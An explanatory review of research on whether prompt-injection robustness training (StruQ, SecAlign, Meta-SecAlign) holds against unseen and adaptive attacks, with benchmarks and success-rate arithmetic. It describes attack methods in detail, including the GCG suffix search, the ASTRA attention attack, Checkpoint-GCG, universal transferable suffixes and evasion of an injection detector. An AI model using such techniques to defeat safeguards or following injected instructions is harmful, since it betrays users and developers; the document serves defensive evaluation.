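# Does training against prompt injection hold up against unseen and adaptive attacks?

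## What robustness training does and what counts as an unseen attack

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attacker puts an instruction in text the model will process, and the model follows it as if it came from the user or developer. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the chat to override higher-priority instructions. In an indirect injection, the instruction is in content the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output. Indirect injection is especially dangerous for agents, which are models that use tools to take actions such as sending email, editing files or running code.

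One response to prompt injection is robustness training, which is any fine-tuning (continued training on chosen examples) that aims to make the model ignore injected instructions. But the examples contain particular attacks, and an attacker can write a different one.

### A poisoned email

Suppose a user asks an assistant with tools for reading and sending email to summarize the morning's mail and answer anything urgent. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction for any AI system that reads it to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. When the assistant reads the inbox, that instruction enters the same stream of text as the user's request. If the assistant then sends the invoices, the attack has succeeded, whether or not the user also gets a summary. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, cite a similar real incident in which an attacker hid instructions in the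 title of an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and a coding agent that read the title ran the attacker's code.

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, trace the weakness to prompt injection to sending commands and data over one channel, a mistake much older than language models. Payphone callers once got free calls by playing a 2600 Hz tone into the handset, because the telephone switch took its control signals from the line that carried the voice. Databases had the same flaw, and developers fixed it by passing the command and the data as separate arguments. A language model takes everything as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), so it has to learn to respect any boundary within that sequence.

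The threat model in this line of work assumes a fairly strong attacker. The developer and the user are honest, but the author of the data is not. The attacker can add anything to the data and knows the user's request and how the software formats it, but cannot change either. Real attackers will often know less. Jailbreaks, where the user is the adversary, are a separate problem. Chen, Peng and colleagues also exclude cases where the agent must decide for itself whether to trust a source, and cases where the user wants it to follow instructions in the data, as when someone asks an assistant to do whatever the landlord's email requires.

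### The basic recipe

Robustness training starts by labeling untrusted data. Chat models receive their input as a list of messages, each with a role such as "system" or "user", and software joins the messages into one string with reserved markers between them. The developer adds a role for untrusted data or reuses the existing role for tool outputs. The software must keep genuine markers out of the data, but an attacker can still type an imitation of them, or a fake answer that makes the user's task look finished. The label alone does nothing, so the model must learn from examples to read instructions under it without obeying them.

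These training examples can be built from ordinary instruction-tuning datasets. Meta-SecAlign, a widely tested defense, starts from a sample that has a user instruction and some accompanying data. Its training script picks another sample at random, wraps that sample's instruction in a fixed attack template, and pastes the result at the beginning or end of the first sample's data. The undefended model then writes the desirable answer by responding to the clean sample and the undesirable answer by responding to the injected task alone. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the desirable answer relative to the undesirable one on the poisoned input. No human has to label anything, and because the desirable answers come from the original model, the training has a reasonable chance of preserving utility, the model's performance on legitimate work.

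In an example pair from Chen, Peng and colleagues' own data, which differs mainly in having a more elaborate injection, the user asks for a program that finds the prime numbers in a range. The accompanying data contains the range and an injected instruction to produce an anagram of a short word, presented as a final validation step. The desirable answer is the program, and the undesirable one is the anagram.

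Variants of robustness training differ in how they teach the right behavior. StruQ fine-tunes the model on answers that address the user's instruction. Anthropic trains its Claude models with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

### What a fixed attack set leaves out

In the Meta-SecAlign recipe the injections come from templates that someone wrote before training began. Adversarial training replaces the templates with a search against the model as it trains. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim for image classifiers as a min-max problem, and it carries over to prompt injection with a change of letters:

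`minimize over θ:  average over (u, d, y) of [ maximum over a in A of L(θ, u, d + a, y) ]`

Here θ stands for the model's weights, u for the user's instruction, d for the data, and y for the right answer. A is the set of injections open to the attacker, and d + a is the data with injection a inserted. L is the loss, which grows as the model gives the right answer less probability. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the injection that raises the loss most for the current weights. The defender solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that injection. The worst injection depends on θ, so a training program attacks the current weights, updates them on what the attack found, and attacks again.

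With a fixed attack set Q the objective becomes:

`minimize over θ:  average over (u, d, y) and over a in Q of L(θ, u, d + a, y)`

This objective no longer includes a maximum, and the choice of a no longer depends on θ, so the model's remaining weakness against text outside Q doesn't affect the objective's value. Training can bring this average close to zero while the maximum over A remains as high as it was. A near-zero value therefore means only that the injections in Q have stopped working, whereas a near-zero value of the min-max objective would mean that almost no allowed injection works. Actual adversarial training falls between the two, because a search over text finds the best attack within its budget rather than the true maximum.

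Research on image classification between 2016 and 2018 showed that a defense can do well against one kind of attack and remain vulnerable to others. These attacks use perturbations, pixel changes too small to notice that make a classifier give a wrong label. The method that takes the least computation is a single step along the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained classifiers on single-step perturbations and found that they then scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones, because perturbations computed from the true label revealed that label. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found a deeper fault. Single-step training had made the network's loss curve so sharply around each image that a single gradient step no longer produced a strong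 attack. Perturbations computed on an undefended network caused a 36.3% error rate on the defended one, against 26.6% for perturbations computed on the defended network itself. Mądry and colleagues instead computed each training perturbation in many steps, and their networks held up better. Under the strongest attacks in their tests, accuracy was 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs on which the same network reached 87% without an attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a leading conference, found that seven relied on similarly making gradients unusable for attacks, and developed attacks that get around the effect.

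Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, apply the lesson to language models. In their reading, only training that optimizes the attacks inside the loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only for the space of attacks that the optimization covered. The image results showed the same restriction, since accuracy on digits fell sharply soon after the perturbations exceeded the size used in training. But a perturbation has a measurable size, so Mądry and colleagues could define the allowed set as every change below a threshold, whereas an injection can be any text and there is no comparable way to draw the boundary of A.

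### How attackers search

The simplest injections are hand-written templates, which need no access to the model. Stronger attackers try to solve the inner maximization directly, using four main methods.

Gradient-based attacks need access to the model's weights and gradients (white-box access). They estimate how swapping each token would change the probability of the output the attacker wants, and keep the swaps that increase it. The best-known is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). According to Nasr and colleagues, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimize a 20-token suffix. The suffixes are usually unreadable, so a filter for improbable text can catch many of them.

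Search-based attacks are black-box, meaning the attacker sends inputs and sees only the outputs, sometimes with a confidence score. A second language model proposes injections, a judge scores how close each one came to succeeding, and the best go through another round of rewriting. A genetic algorithm or a tree search can manage the candidates.

A reinforcement-learning attack trains a model to write better injections by updating its weights, with a reward each time the target follows one. This takes a great many queries to the target but no access to its weights. OpenAI trained such an attacker end to end against a browser agent to find weaknesses before outsiders did.

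Human attackers need only a way to submit text and see what the agent does. They use the responses to guess how the defense works, then try something else. Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 of them through an online competition.

These families describe where the attack text comes from, which is separate from whether an attack is static or adaptive. An adaptive attacker revises the text using feedback from the defended model or knowledge of how the defense works. If someone replays a successful injection unchanged against another model, the attack is static, however much computation went into finding the injection.

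### Five kinds of novelty

A claim that a model resists unseen attacks can refer to at least five different things.

The smallest change from the training attacks is in the wording or template. The attacker makes the same request in different words, puts it at a different point in the data, or embeds it in a forged reply when the training examples used a plain order to disregard the user.

The injected goal can change while the way it is presented stays the same. Goals drawn from instruction data tend to be harmless small tasks like the anagram. In a test, the goal may be to obtain the user's shipping address. In one case from DTaP-Bench, a collection of agent tasks in twelve domains, the goal is to produce a plausible but wrong medical diagnosis. This case is hard because the user had also asked for a diagnosis, so the injection does not stand out as a change of subject.

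A test can also use an attack family that was absent from training, such as gradient-based suffixes against a model trained only on templates. Testing a new algorithm from a family used in training is milder. For example, PAIR and TAP both use one language model to refine attacks on another, so testing a PAIR-trained model on TAP introduces a new algorithm within the same search family.

The agent environment can also be unseen. A model may be trained on single questions with a paragraph of data attached, and later handle a long task with tools and document formats that were not part of its training. The injection may arrive partway through that task, or from several tools at once.

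Finally, the attacker can have a larger budget or more access than the evaluation assumed. For example, the attacker might get 800 attempts per task when the evaluation allowed one, or obtain the weights of a model that its designers tested only against black-box attacks.

A defense that succeeds against one of these may still fail against another. StruQ, trained on hand-written injections, cut the success rate of every manual attack in its tests to below 2%, but GCG still succeeded in 58% of cases on a Llama model. Meta-SecAlign applied to Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, let through 2.2% of the static attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, 45.9% of those in DTaP-Bench, and 78.8% on a subset of AgentDojo when a genetic search had 800 attempts per case. These results show that low success rates for static attacks do not carry over. The Meta-SecAlign comparisons don't show which change raised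 the rate, because DTaP-Bench has stronger injections as well as new environments, and the genetic search differs from the static set in wording, attack family and number of attempts.

### Counting attempts

Budget calls for some arithmetic, because two different quantities go by the name of attack success rate, or ASR. The per-attempt ASR is the share of attempts that succeed. ASR@k is the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability p, a run of k failures would have probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore:

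`ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k`

With p at 1%, ASR@100 is about 63%. With p at 0.1%, ASR@800 is about 55%. A per-attempt rate is therefore not directly comparable with an ASR@k, and ASR@k values at different k are not directly comparable with each other. In a test of Claude as a browser agent, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment but calculated the rate over individual attacks. The company wrote that a 1% rate by this measure "still represents meaningful risk".

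Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can miss in either direction. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates at three budgets on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) has rates at two budgets for later Claude models. Putting each single-attempt rate into the formula gives these predictions:

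| Model | ASR at one attempt | k | Formula | Reported ASR@k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates ASR every time, and badly at 100 attempts, most likely because test cases differ in difficulty. If one of 100 test cases falls to every attempt and the other 99 never fall, the per-attempt ASR and ASR@100 are both 1%, but the formula gives 63% for ASR@100. Real test sets lie between that extreme and one where every case has the same success probability p. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models jailbreak attempts by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible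 family of curves between 0 and 1). In this model, when the number of attempts k is large, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks roughly as k^(−α), where a small α means that many requests are very hard to break. If α is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in attempts cuts the unbroken share only tenfold. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, but accepts that averaging over unequal prompts produces something close to one.

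The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts (k) increases. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that only scrambles the surface of the text did worse than a trained attacker model at k = 1 but better by k = 15.

Repeating an attack can also reveal less than the number of attempts suggests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that k attempts are meaningful only if they differ, which requires variation in the attack text or randomness in the target. If a model always answers identically, sending it the same injection a hundred times is equivalent to sending it once.

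Adaptive attacks, by contrast, can raise ASR@k above what the initial p suggests, because a search method that learns from its first 50 failures has a better chance on its 51st attempt than on its first. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the same formula but warn that it may not describe adaptive attacks or requests that vary in difficulty.

Judging errors also accumulate as k grows. If an automatic judge wrongly reported success once in a thousand attempts, independently each time, it would produce an ASR@800 of 55% for a model that never obeyed an injection. Chen, Peng and colleagues checked 1,024 outputs by hand and found that one benchmark's official test had wrongly counted 67 of them as successes. The test looks for a particular word in the response, and the errors often arose because that word occurred inside a longer one. Nguyen and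 colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model, 100 times each without a jailbreak. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted success on all 50 requests, while a language model that graded the content of the answers counted success on 25.

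## StruQ and SecAlign under new injected goals and gradient attacks

StruQ and its successor SecAlign have public models, code and training recipes, and several groups have since attacked them. Both defenses were trained on simple hand-written injections and then tested against stronger attacks.

### StruQ's training and held-out attacks

StruQ combines a front end with a fine-tuned model. The front end separates the user's instruction from the data with reserved tokens, and deletes any copy of those delimiters from the data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model to follow only the user's instruction, starting from the base models Llama-7B and Mistral-7B and a public instruction dataset. They left half of the samples clean, along with any that had no data. In half of the remaining samples, they added an instruction from another sample to the end of the data, with no disguise (a "naive"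 attack). In the others, they added a fake answer to the user's request, framed by invented delimiters, followed by the new instruction (a "completion" attack).

The held-out attacks included orders to disregard the user, control characters that imitate the deletion of earlier text, completion attacks with other delimiters, injections in Chinese and Spanish, 20 successful entries from a public prompt-hacking contest, and two optimized attacks, GCG and TAP. Apart from the contest entries, every test attack had the same goal of making the model print the word "Hacked". The tests used 208 samples from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the injection always came at the end of the data.

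The hand-written attacks almost never worked after training. Even the success rate of a completion attack that copied the real delimiters fell from 96% to 0% on both models, partly because of the filter. The choice of training template also mattered. Without the front end, the strongest of six hand-written attacks succeeded in 41% of cases on an undefended Llama model. Training on naive injections alone reduced this to 16%, training on completion attacks alone reduced it to 3%, and training on both reduced it to 0%. When Chen and colleagues instead trained the model to reject inputs with the wrong delimiters, the rate rose to 70%.

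They also compared StruQ with BIPIA, an earlier training defense that used human-written malicious injections. Orders to disregard the user succeeded against the BIPIA model in 5% of cases on BIPIA's test set, but in 54% on StruQ's. So even switching to another hand-written test set can remove most of a defense's apparent protection.

Chen and colleagues then attacked StruQ with knowledge of how it works. The filter only removes delimiters that match its list, so they tried nine near-misses that changed the number of hash marks, the capitalization, the spacing or the spelling, or substituted a word of similar meaning. These worked in 61% to 93% of cases on the undefended models and in at most 1% on the defended ones. The reserved delimiters have their own token representations, while the model processes a near-miss as ordinary text. This test was adaptive but narrow, since it covered only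 one possible weakness in the defense.

The optimized attacks did much better. TAP, in which a second language model rewrites the injection about 100 times, succeeded in 9% of cases on Llama and 36% on Mistral. GCG succeeded in 58% on Llama and 56% on Mistral. Chen and colleagues attribute this to tailoring the injection to the user's request. Of the TAP injections they generated against StruQ, 68% were closely related in meaning to the request. When the user asked for directions, for example, TAP presented the attacker's word as a signal of arrival. The training injections came from random other samples and had no such connection.

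### What SecAlign added

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traced StruQ's weakness to its training objective, which raises the probability of the right answer to a poisoned input but doesn't directly lower the probability of the wrong one. For an image classifier with ten labels, raising one has nearly the same effect as lowering the other, because probability added to the right label has to come from the other nine. A language model has far more possible responses, so the right answer can gain probability while the answer to the injection loses very little.

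SecAlign therefore introduced the pairs of desirable and undesirable answers that Meta-SecAlign also uses, and trains on them with a method called direct preference optimization. For a poisoned input x, a desirable answer y_w and an undesirable answer y_l, the loss is:

`L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )`

π is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref is the probability under the same model before this training. σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the model favors y_w over y_l more strongly than it did before, and the division by π_ref discourages the model from drifting too far in other respects. On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the undesirable answers to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without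 making the desirable answers less likely.

The training attacks were as simple as before, with 90% naive injections and 10% completion attacks. Chen and colleagues wrote them all before training started. They considered optimizing the injections against the model at every step, as in the min-max objective, but estimated that doing this with GCG would take thousands of GPU hours even on a small dataset.

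Hand-written attacks, including kinds absent from training, had a 0% attack success rate (ASR) on all five SecAlign models. Three optimized attacks were also absent from training: GCG; AdvPrompter, which trains a second language model to write suffixes; and NeuralExec, which looks for one wrapper that works across many inputs. The table gives the ASR for GCG and for whichever of the three did best.

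| Model | StruQ, GCG | StruQ, best of three | SecAlign, GCG | SecAlign, best of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | 60% | 60% | 14% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 41% | 41% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B | 43% | 43% | 9% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15% | 27% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 4% | 45% | 0% | 8% |

These figures again come from attacks that aimed to make the model print "Hacked". Chen and colleagues also tested other goals on SEP, a benchmark of 9,100 samples, each with its own injected task. An instruction to disregard the user succeeded against SecAlign in 6.5% of cases when it came at the end of the data, where the training injections had been, and in 11% when it came at the start. Against the undefended model, the rates were 64% and 54.7%. On InjecAgent, a benchmark in which injections are meant to trigger malicious tool calls, SecAlign cut the attack success rate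 from 75.9% to 0%. But the SEP test used only that one hand-written attack, and the optimized attacks targeted only the word "Hacked", so optimized injections with varied goals were still untested.

### How GCG finds a suffix

GCG began as a jailbreaking method. For prompt injection, the attacker writes the injected instruction in plain words and adds a suffix of 20 tokens, which can start out as a row of exclamation marks. The attacker also chooses a target output, such as the word "Hacked". The loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce it:

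`loss(s) = −[ log P(y_1 | x, s) + log P(y_2 | x, s, y_1) + … + log P(y_m | x, s, y_1 … y_(m−1)) ]`

In this formula, x is the whole input up to the suffix, s is the suffix, and y_1 to y_m are the tokens of the target output. The loss is close to zero when the model is almost certain to begin its response with the target.

With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens there are about 10^100 possible suffixes, so the attacker has to search. Each step goes as follows:

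1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 positions. This gives a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of what would happen to the loss if that token went into that position.
2. Keep the 256 most promising tokens at each position, which makes 5,120 possible single-token substitutions.
3. Pick 512 of these at random, run the model on each, and measure the real loss.
4. Keep the best one and start again from there.

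Over the usual 500 rounds, this comes to 256,000 evaluations for a single test case, and Chen and colleagues report that each sample took more than 30 minutes in the SecAlign experiments. Only the first step needs gradients, which require white-box access.

### Why StruQ scores both 4% and 60%

Later papers give different success rates for GCG against StruQ. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) reports about 60%, while *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) cites a claim of 4% by StruQ's creators. Both figures match the table above, which lists 60% for StruQ on Llama-7B (58% in the original StruQ experiments) and 4% on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Llama-7B is a base model, so StruQ's training also has to teach it to follow instructions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had already been through Meta's much larger instruction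 tuning, which Chen and colleagues suspect makes a model easier to secure.

However, the 4% from one GCG run is a poor guide to how safe that model was. AdvPrompter succeeded against the same model 45% of the time. Pandya and colleagues also ran GCG, with the same target word and the same 20-token suffix, and it broke a StruQ-defended Llama 3 model in 23 of 40 cases (57.5%). On Mistral, it succeeded in 28 of 40. They found that GCG's results depend heavily on the tokens it starts from, which may explain some of the gap between the 4% and their Llama 3 result.

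### New goals and adapted delimiters

Jia and colleagues objected that a model may resist printing one fixed word and still follow other injected instructions. They took the released StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct and drew both the user's task and the injected task from two benchmarks. OpenPromptInjection covers seven language tasks, including spam detection, summarization and grammar correction, and pairs them to make 4,900 cases. MMLU-PI, which Jia and colleagues built from multiple-choice exam questions, has 1,000 cases.

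They measured the attack success value, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well the model's responses answer the injected task. For a multiple-choice question, it is the share of responses that match the attacker's answer. They used two attacks. The hand-written "combined" attack joins a fake answer, line breaks and an order to ignore the user. The other is GCG, which they ran on only 50 cases from the first benchmark and 25 from the second because it takes so much computation. They also placed the optimized tokens before the injected instruction, whereas the earlier tests had placed them after it.

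For the adapted version of each attack, Jia and colleagues tried to get around the delimiter filter by framing the injection with tokens similar to the reserved delimiters. They searched the vocabulary for the tokens whose embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent tokens, are closest to those of the delimiters.

| Model | Benchmark | Combined | Combined, adapted | GCG | GCG, adapted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
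| Undefended | OpenPromptInjection | 0.52 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | OpenPromptInjection | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | OpenPromptInjection | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Undefended | MMLU-PI | 0.46 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | MMLU-PI | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | MMLU-PI | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Resistance to hand-written attacks may well have held up fully under the new goals. Jia and colleagues read the "combined" columns as evidence that these attacks still have some effect, but that seems too strong, at least for MMLU-PI. A model that ignores the injection but gets the user's question wrong will sometimes pick the attacker's letter by chance. The StruQ model answered only 35% of these questions correctly without any attack. If its wrong answers were spread evenly over the three other letters, it would pick the attacker's letter about 22% of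 the time, more than the 10% that Jia and colleagues observed.

The GCG results are harder to dismiss. GCG's success rate against SecAlign was 0% in the original evaluation of this model, but here it was 24% on the first benchmark and 46% once the attack used the lookalike delimiters. Multiple-choice questions probably inflate GCG's success rate too, because the attacker's letter is already a plausible answer to the user's question and the optimized tokens only have to make the model prefer it. The OpenPromptInjection figures are therefore more reliable, but even they combine the effects of two changes, the new goals and the new position of the optimized tokens, and 50 cases is a small sample.

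The lookalike delimiters had little effect by themselves. They raised the combined attack's success rate from 0.03 to 0.09 against StruQ and slightly lowered it against SecAlign, which fits StruQ's own near-miss results. When used with a gradient search, they added about 0.2 on OpenPromptInjection. So a defense can pass an adaptive test that exploits one weakness but fail when the attacker also uses a gradient search.

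The same experiments showed that the defenses can reduce answer quality. The original evaluations had compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, which both the defended and undefended versions beat easily. In direct comparisons with the undefended Llama3-8B-Instruct, where 50% would mean equal quality, StruQ's answers won 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's won 36.4%. The versions trained from the base Llama3-8B were near parity, at 48% and 55%.

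Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI trained with its "instruction hierarchy" to rank system instructions above user instructions and user instructions above tool outputs. The combined attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two benchmarks. In the SecAlign experiments, Chen and colleagues had measured a 1% success rate on the same model with an injection that told it to disregard the user and output the single target word. They had placed the data in a tool output, which the hierarchy ranks lowest. Jia and colleagues do not report doing so, which may explain part of the difference.

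### Steering the model's attention

GCG may rarely succeed against SecAlign because few working suffixes exist, or because GCG is bad at finding them. To test the second explanation, Pandya and colleagues compared ordinary GCG on 50 examples with an otherwise identical version that picks candidate substitutions at random instead of using the gradient. Averaged over several starting points, the two did equally well. A gradient describes how the loss responds to a very small change, but replacing a token is a large one, so the estimates GCG used to pick candidates were close to worthless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had encountered a similar obstacle in image classifiers.

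Pandya and colleagues' answer was to give the search a different loss. When a language model produces its next token, components called attention heads each distribute a weight of 1 over all the tokens so far, which determines how much the head draws on each of them. A model typically has more than a thousand heads. If the injected instruction were the only text in the input, the model would follow it, so the attack, called ASTRA, looks for tokens that make the heads ignore everything else:

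`attention loss = sum over heads h of w_h · (1 − share of h's attention that falls on the injected instruction)`

Most heads have little influence on whether the model prints the attacker's word. To set the weights w_h, Pandya and colleagues measured how strongly the probability of the target output responds to small changes in each head's attention, averaged this over a set of ordinary inputs, and set w_h to zero for the lowest 75% of heads. Gradients suit attention weights better than tokens because attention weights can change by small amounts.

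The attack then runs in two phases. The first uses the same token substitutions as GCG but minimizes the attention loss. The second starts from the best result and runs ordinary GCG on the target output. In the runs that Pandya and colleagues plot, the first phase takes 350 steps and the second takes 150. ASTRA and plain GCG therefore had the same number of steps and candidates. Against SecAlign, with the target word unchanged, they succeeded in the following shares of 40 cases:

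| Optimized tokens (before + after the instruction) | Llama 3, GCG | Llama 3, ASTRA | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, ASTRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 + 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 5 + 20 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 10 + 20 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 15 + 20 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

On Mistral, the new loss accounts for most of the increase in attack success. On Llama 3, the token budget matters more, as five extra tokens nearly triple ASTRA's success rate. All the extra tokens went in front of the instruction, so the table doesn't show how much of the increase came from their number and how much from their position. Either way, part of SecAlign's apparent robustness came from the attack format used in the original test. A 20-token suffix is an arbitrary limit for an attacker who controls an entire web page. Pandya and colleagues suggest reporting attack success over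 a range of token budgets and counting a defense as strong if the success rate rises slowly as the budget grows.

GCG alone broke most of the StruQ cases, 28 of 40 on Mistral and 23 of 40 on Llama 3. ASTRA then broke 10 of the remaining 12 on Mistral and 8 of the remaining 17 on Llama 3. Together, the two attacks broke 95% of cases on Mistral and 77.5% on Llama 3.

ASTRA runs about half as fast as GCG, and its memory use grows with the square of the input length. Pandya and colleagues had to drop 10 of their 50 examples for lack of hardware. They used only a fixed target string, but an attacker who wants to steal private data doesn't know in advance what the output should be.

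### Attacking the training checkpoints

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, changed where the search begins. Fine-tuning moves a model's weights gradually from the undefended version to the defended one, and developers can save checkpoints (copies of the model) along the way. Early checkpoints are still easy to attack. Checkpoint-GCG finds a suffix that works on an early checkpoint, starts the search on the next checkpoint from that suffix, and repeats this until it reaches the finished model. Neighboring checkpoints have nearly the same weights, so a suffix that works on one is probably close to a suffix that works on the next.

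On 50 AlpacaFarm samples, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded in up to 100% of cases against StruQ and up to 96% against SecAlign. Ordinary GCG succeeded in 6% against SecAlign on Llama3-8B-Instruct, and giving it as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG barely helped, so the longer search does not explain the result. The choice of target word does not explain it either, since on 20 SEP samples, each with a different injected instruction, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded in 80% of cases and GCG with the same number of steps succeeded in 15%. Using the checkpoints also raised the success rate of BEAST, a second search method, from 0% to 80%.

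Together with ASTRA, this largely settles how to interpret SecAlign's original numbers. Suffixes that defeat the finished model exist for most of the inputs tested, but ordinary GCG couldn't find them when it started from a row of exclamation marks. In terms of the min-max objective, training had made the inner maximum harder to find without lowering it much.

### Do attackers ever have the weights?

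These results may have little bearing on a stranger who puts an injection in an email. GCG needs the model's weights, the user's exact instruction and a great deal of computation for each case. Chen and colleagues assumed white-box access to test SecAlign's limits, and noted that real attackers typically lack it. Pandya and colleagues also concede that an attacker will often not know the full prompt. Checkpoint-GCG also needs the intermediate training checkpoints, which hardly anyone outside the developer has. Yang and colleagues present it mainly as an audit that developers can run before release. They compare it to cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker knows the system, so that a defense that survives will also survive weaker attackers.

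They then removed the unrealistic assumptions one at a time. For an open-weight model, anyone can download both the original and the defended version and build imitation checkpoints by mixing the two:

`θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_original + t · θ_defended`

Yang and colleagues ran the attack on 51 checkpoints between Llama3-8B-Instruct and its SecAlign version. It succeeded on 18 of 20 samples, using an average of 1,205 steps, about 2.4 times GCG's usual limit.

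They optimized one suffix on ten prompts together, so that the attack would work without knowing the user's instruction, and tried it on 198 others. Against SecAlign on Llama3-8B-Instruct, it worked at the first attempt in 75.3% of cases, while a universal suffix from ordinary GCG worked in none. An attacker could prepare such a suffix once and paste it into many documents, so the amount of computation the search takes matters much less. Detecting and banning users who send many similar queries, which Chen and colleagues proposed in the StruQ paper, would also matter much less, because the search runs on the attacker's own machine.

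Finally, Yang and colleagues tested the attack without using the target's weights. They applied the universal suffix from the SecAlign model, unchanged, to Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with a newer base and an improved version of the defense. It succeeded in 63.9% of cases. Five more optimization steps, which used the target's weights, raised this to 78.3%. But suffixes from SecAlign versions of Mistral and Qwen, which belong to different model families, succeeded in 0% of cases against the same target. The objection is therefore much weaker for open-weight models and models with a close public relative, but as far as these experiments go, it still holds for closed models without one.

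An attacker who knows about a detector can include it in the search, which weakens the other objection, that filters can catch most gradient-based suffixes. Jia and colleagues did this with Attention Tracker, which flags an input when the model's attention moves from the user's instruction to something in the data. They added the detector's score to GCG's loss and optimized the tokens in front of the injected instruction. The detector then missed 66% of the attacks on OpenPromptInjection and all of them on MMLU-PI, and every injection that got past it also made the model give the attacker's answer. The model behind the detector was small and had no robustness training, so defeating SecAlign and a filter together should be harder. Jia and colleagues did not try that.

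Filters for gibberish don't stop attacks written in ordinary prose. TAP, which writes readable sentences and doesn't need the model's weights, succeeded in 36% of cases against StruQ on Mistral. The original SecAlign evaluation did not include TAP, and its version of AdvPrompter mostly gave up readability for strength, so it didn't show how well SecAlign, the stronger defense, resists fluent injections from an attacker who sees only the model's outputs. Yang and colleagues note that other groups have since broken these defenses with more realistic adaptive attacks, some trained by reinforcement learning.

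## Meta-SecAlign under search, reinforcement-learning and human attackers

Most of the attacks that broke SecAlign needed access to a model's weights, and many of them only tried to make the model print one word. Attackers who see only the model's outputs have since tried to make SecAlign's successor, Meta-SecAlign, misuse an agent's tools.

### AgentDojo

The main tests of Meta-SecAlign as an agent use AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates the software an agent works with. It has four environments: an office workspace with email, a calendar and a cloud drive; a Slack team chat; a travel agency; and a bank. Each contains invented data and tools for reading and changing it. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill described in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as emailing a security code to an outside address. The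 attacker's text goes into places that an outsider could realistically control and that the agent will read during the user's task, such as the body of an email.

Each pairing of a user task with an injection task from the same environment is one test case. The first release had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs, and the current version has 949 pairs. After the agent finishes, a short program inspects the environment to decide whether the attack succeeded. For example, an injection that tells the agent to send an email succeeds if the email was sent, whatever the agent told the user. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

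This way of scoring can make a weak agent look secure, because an attack succeeds only if the agent chooses the right tool and fills in the right recipient or amount. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. AgentDojo therefore also runs each injection task by itself as a user request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this gives a baseline for whether the agent could do the task at all.

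AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack is a fixed message that tells the agent to carry out the attacker's task before the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues warned against relying on fixed attacks, because it is easy to build a defense against any particular one. They intended other researchers to add adaptive attacks.

### From instruction data to agents

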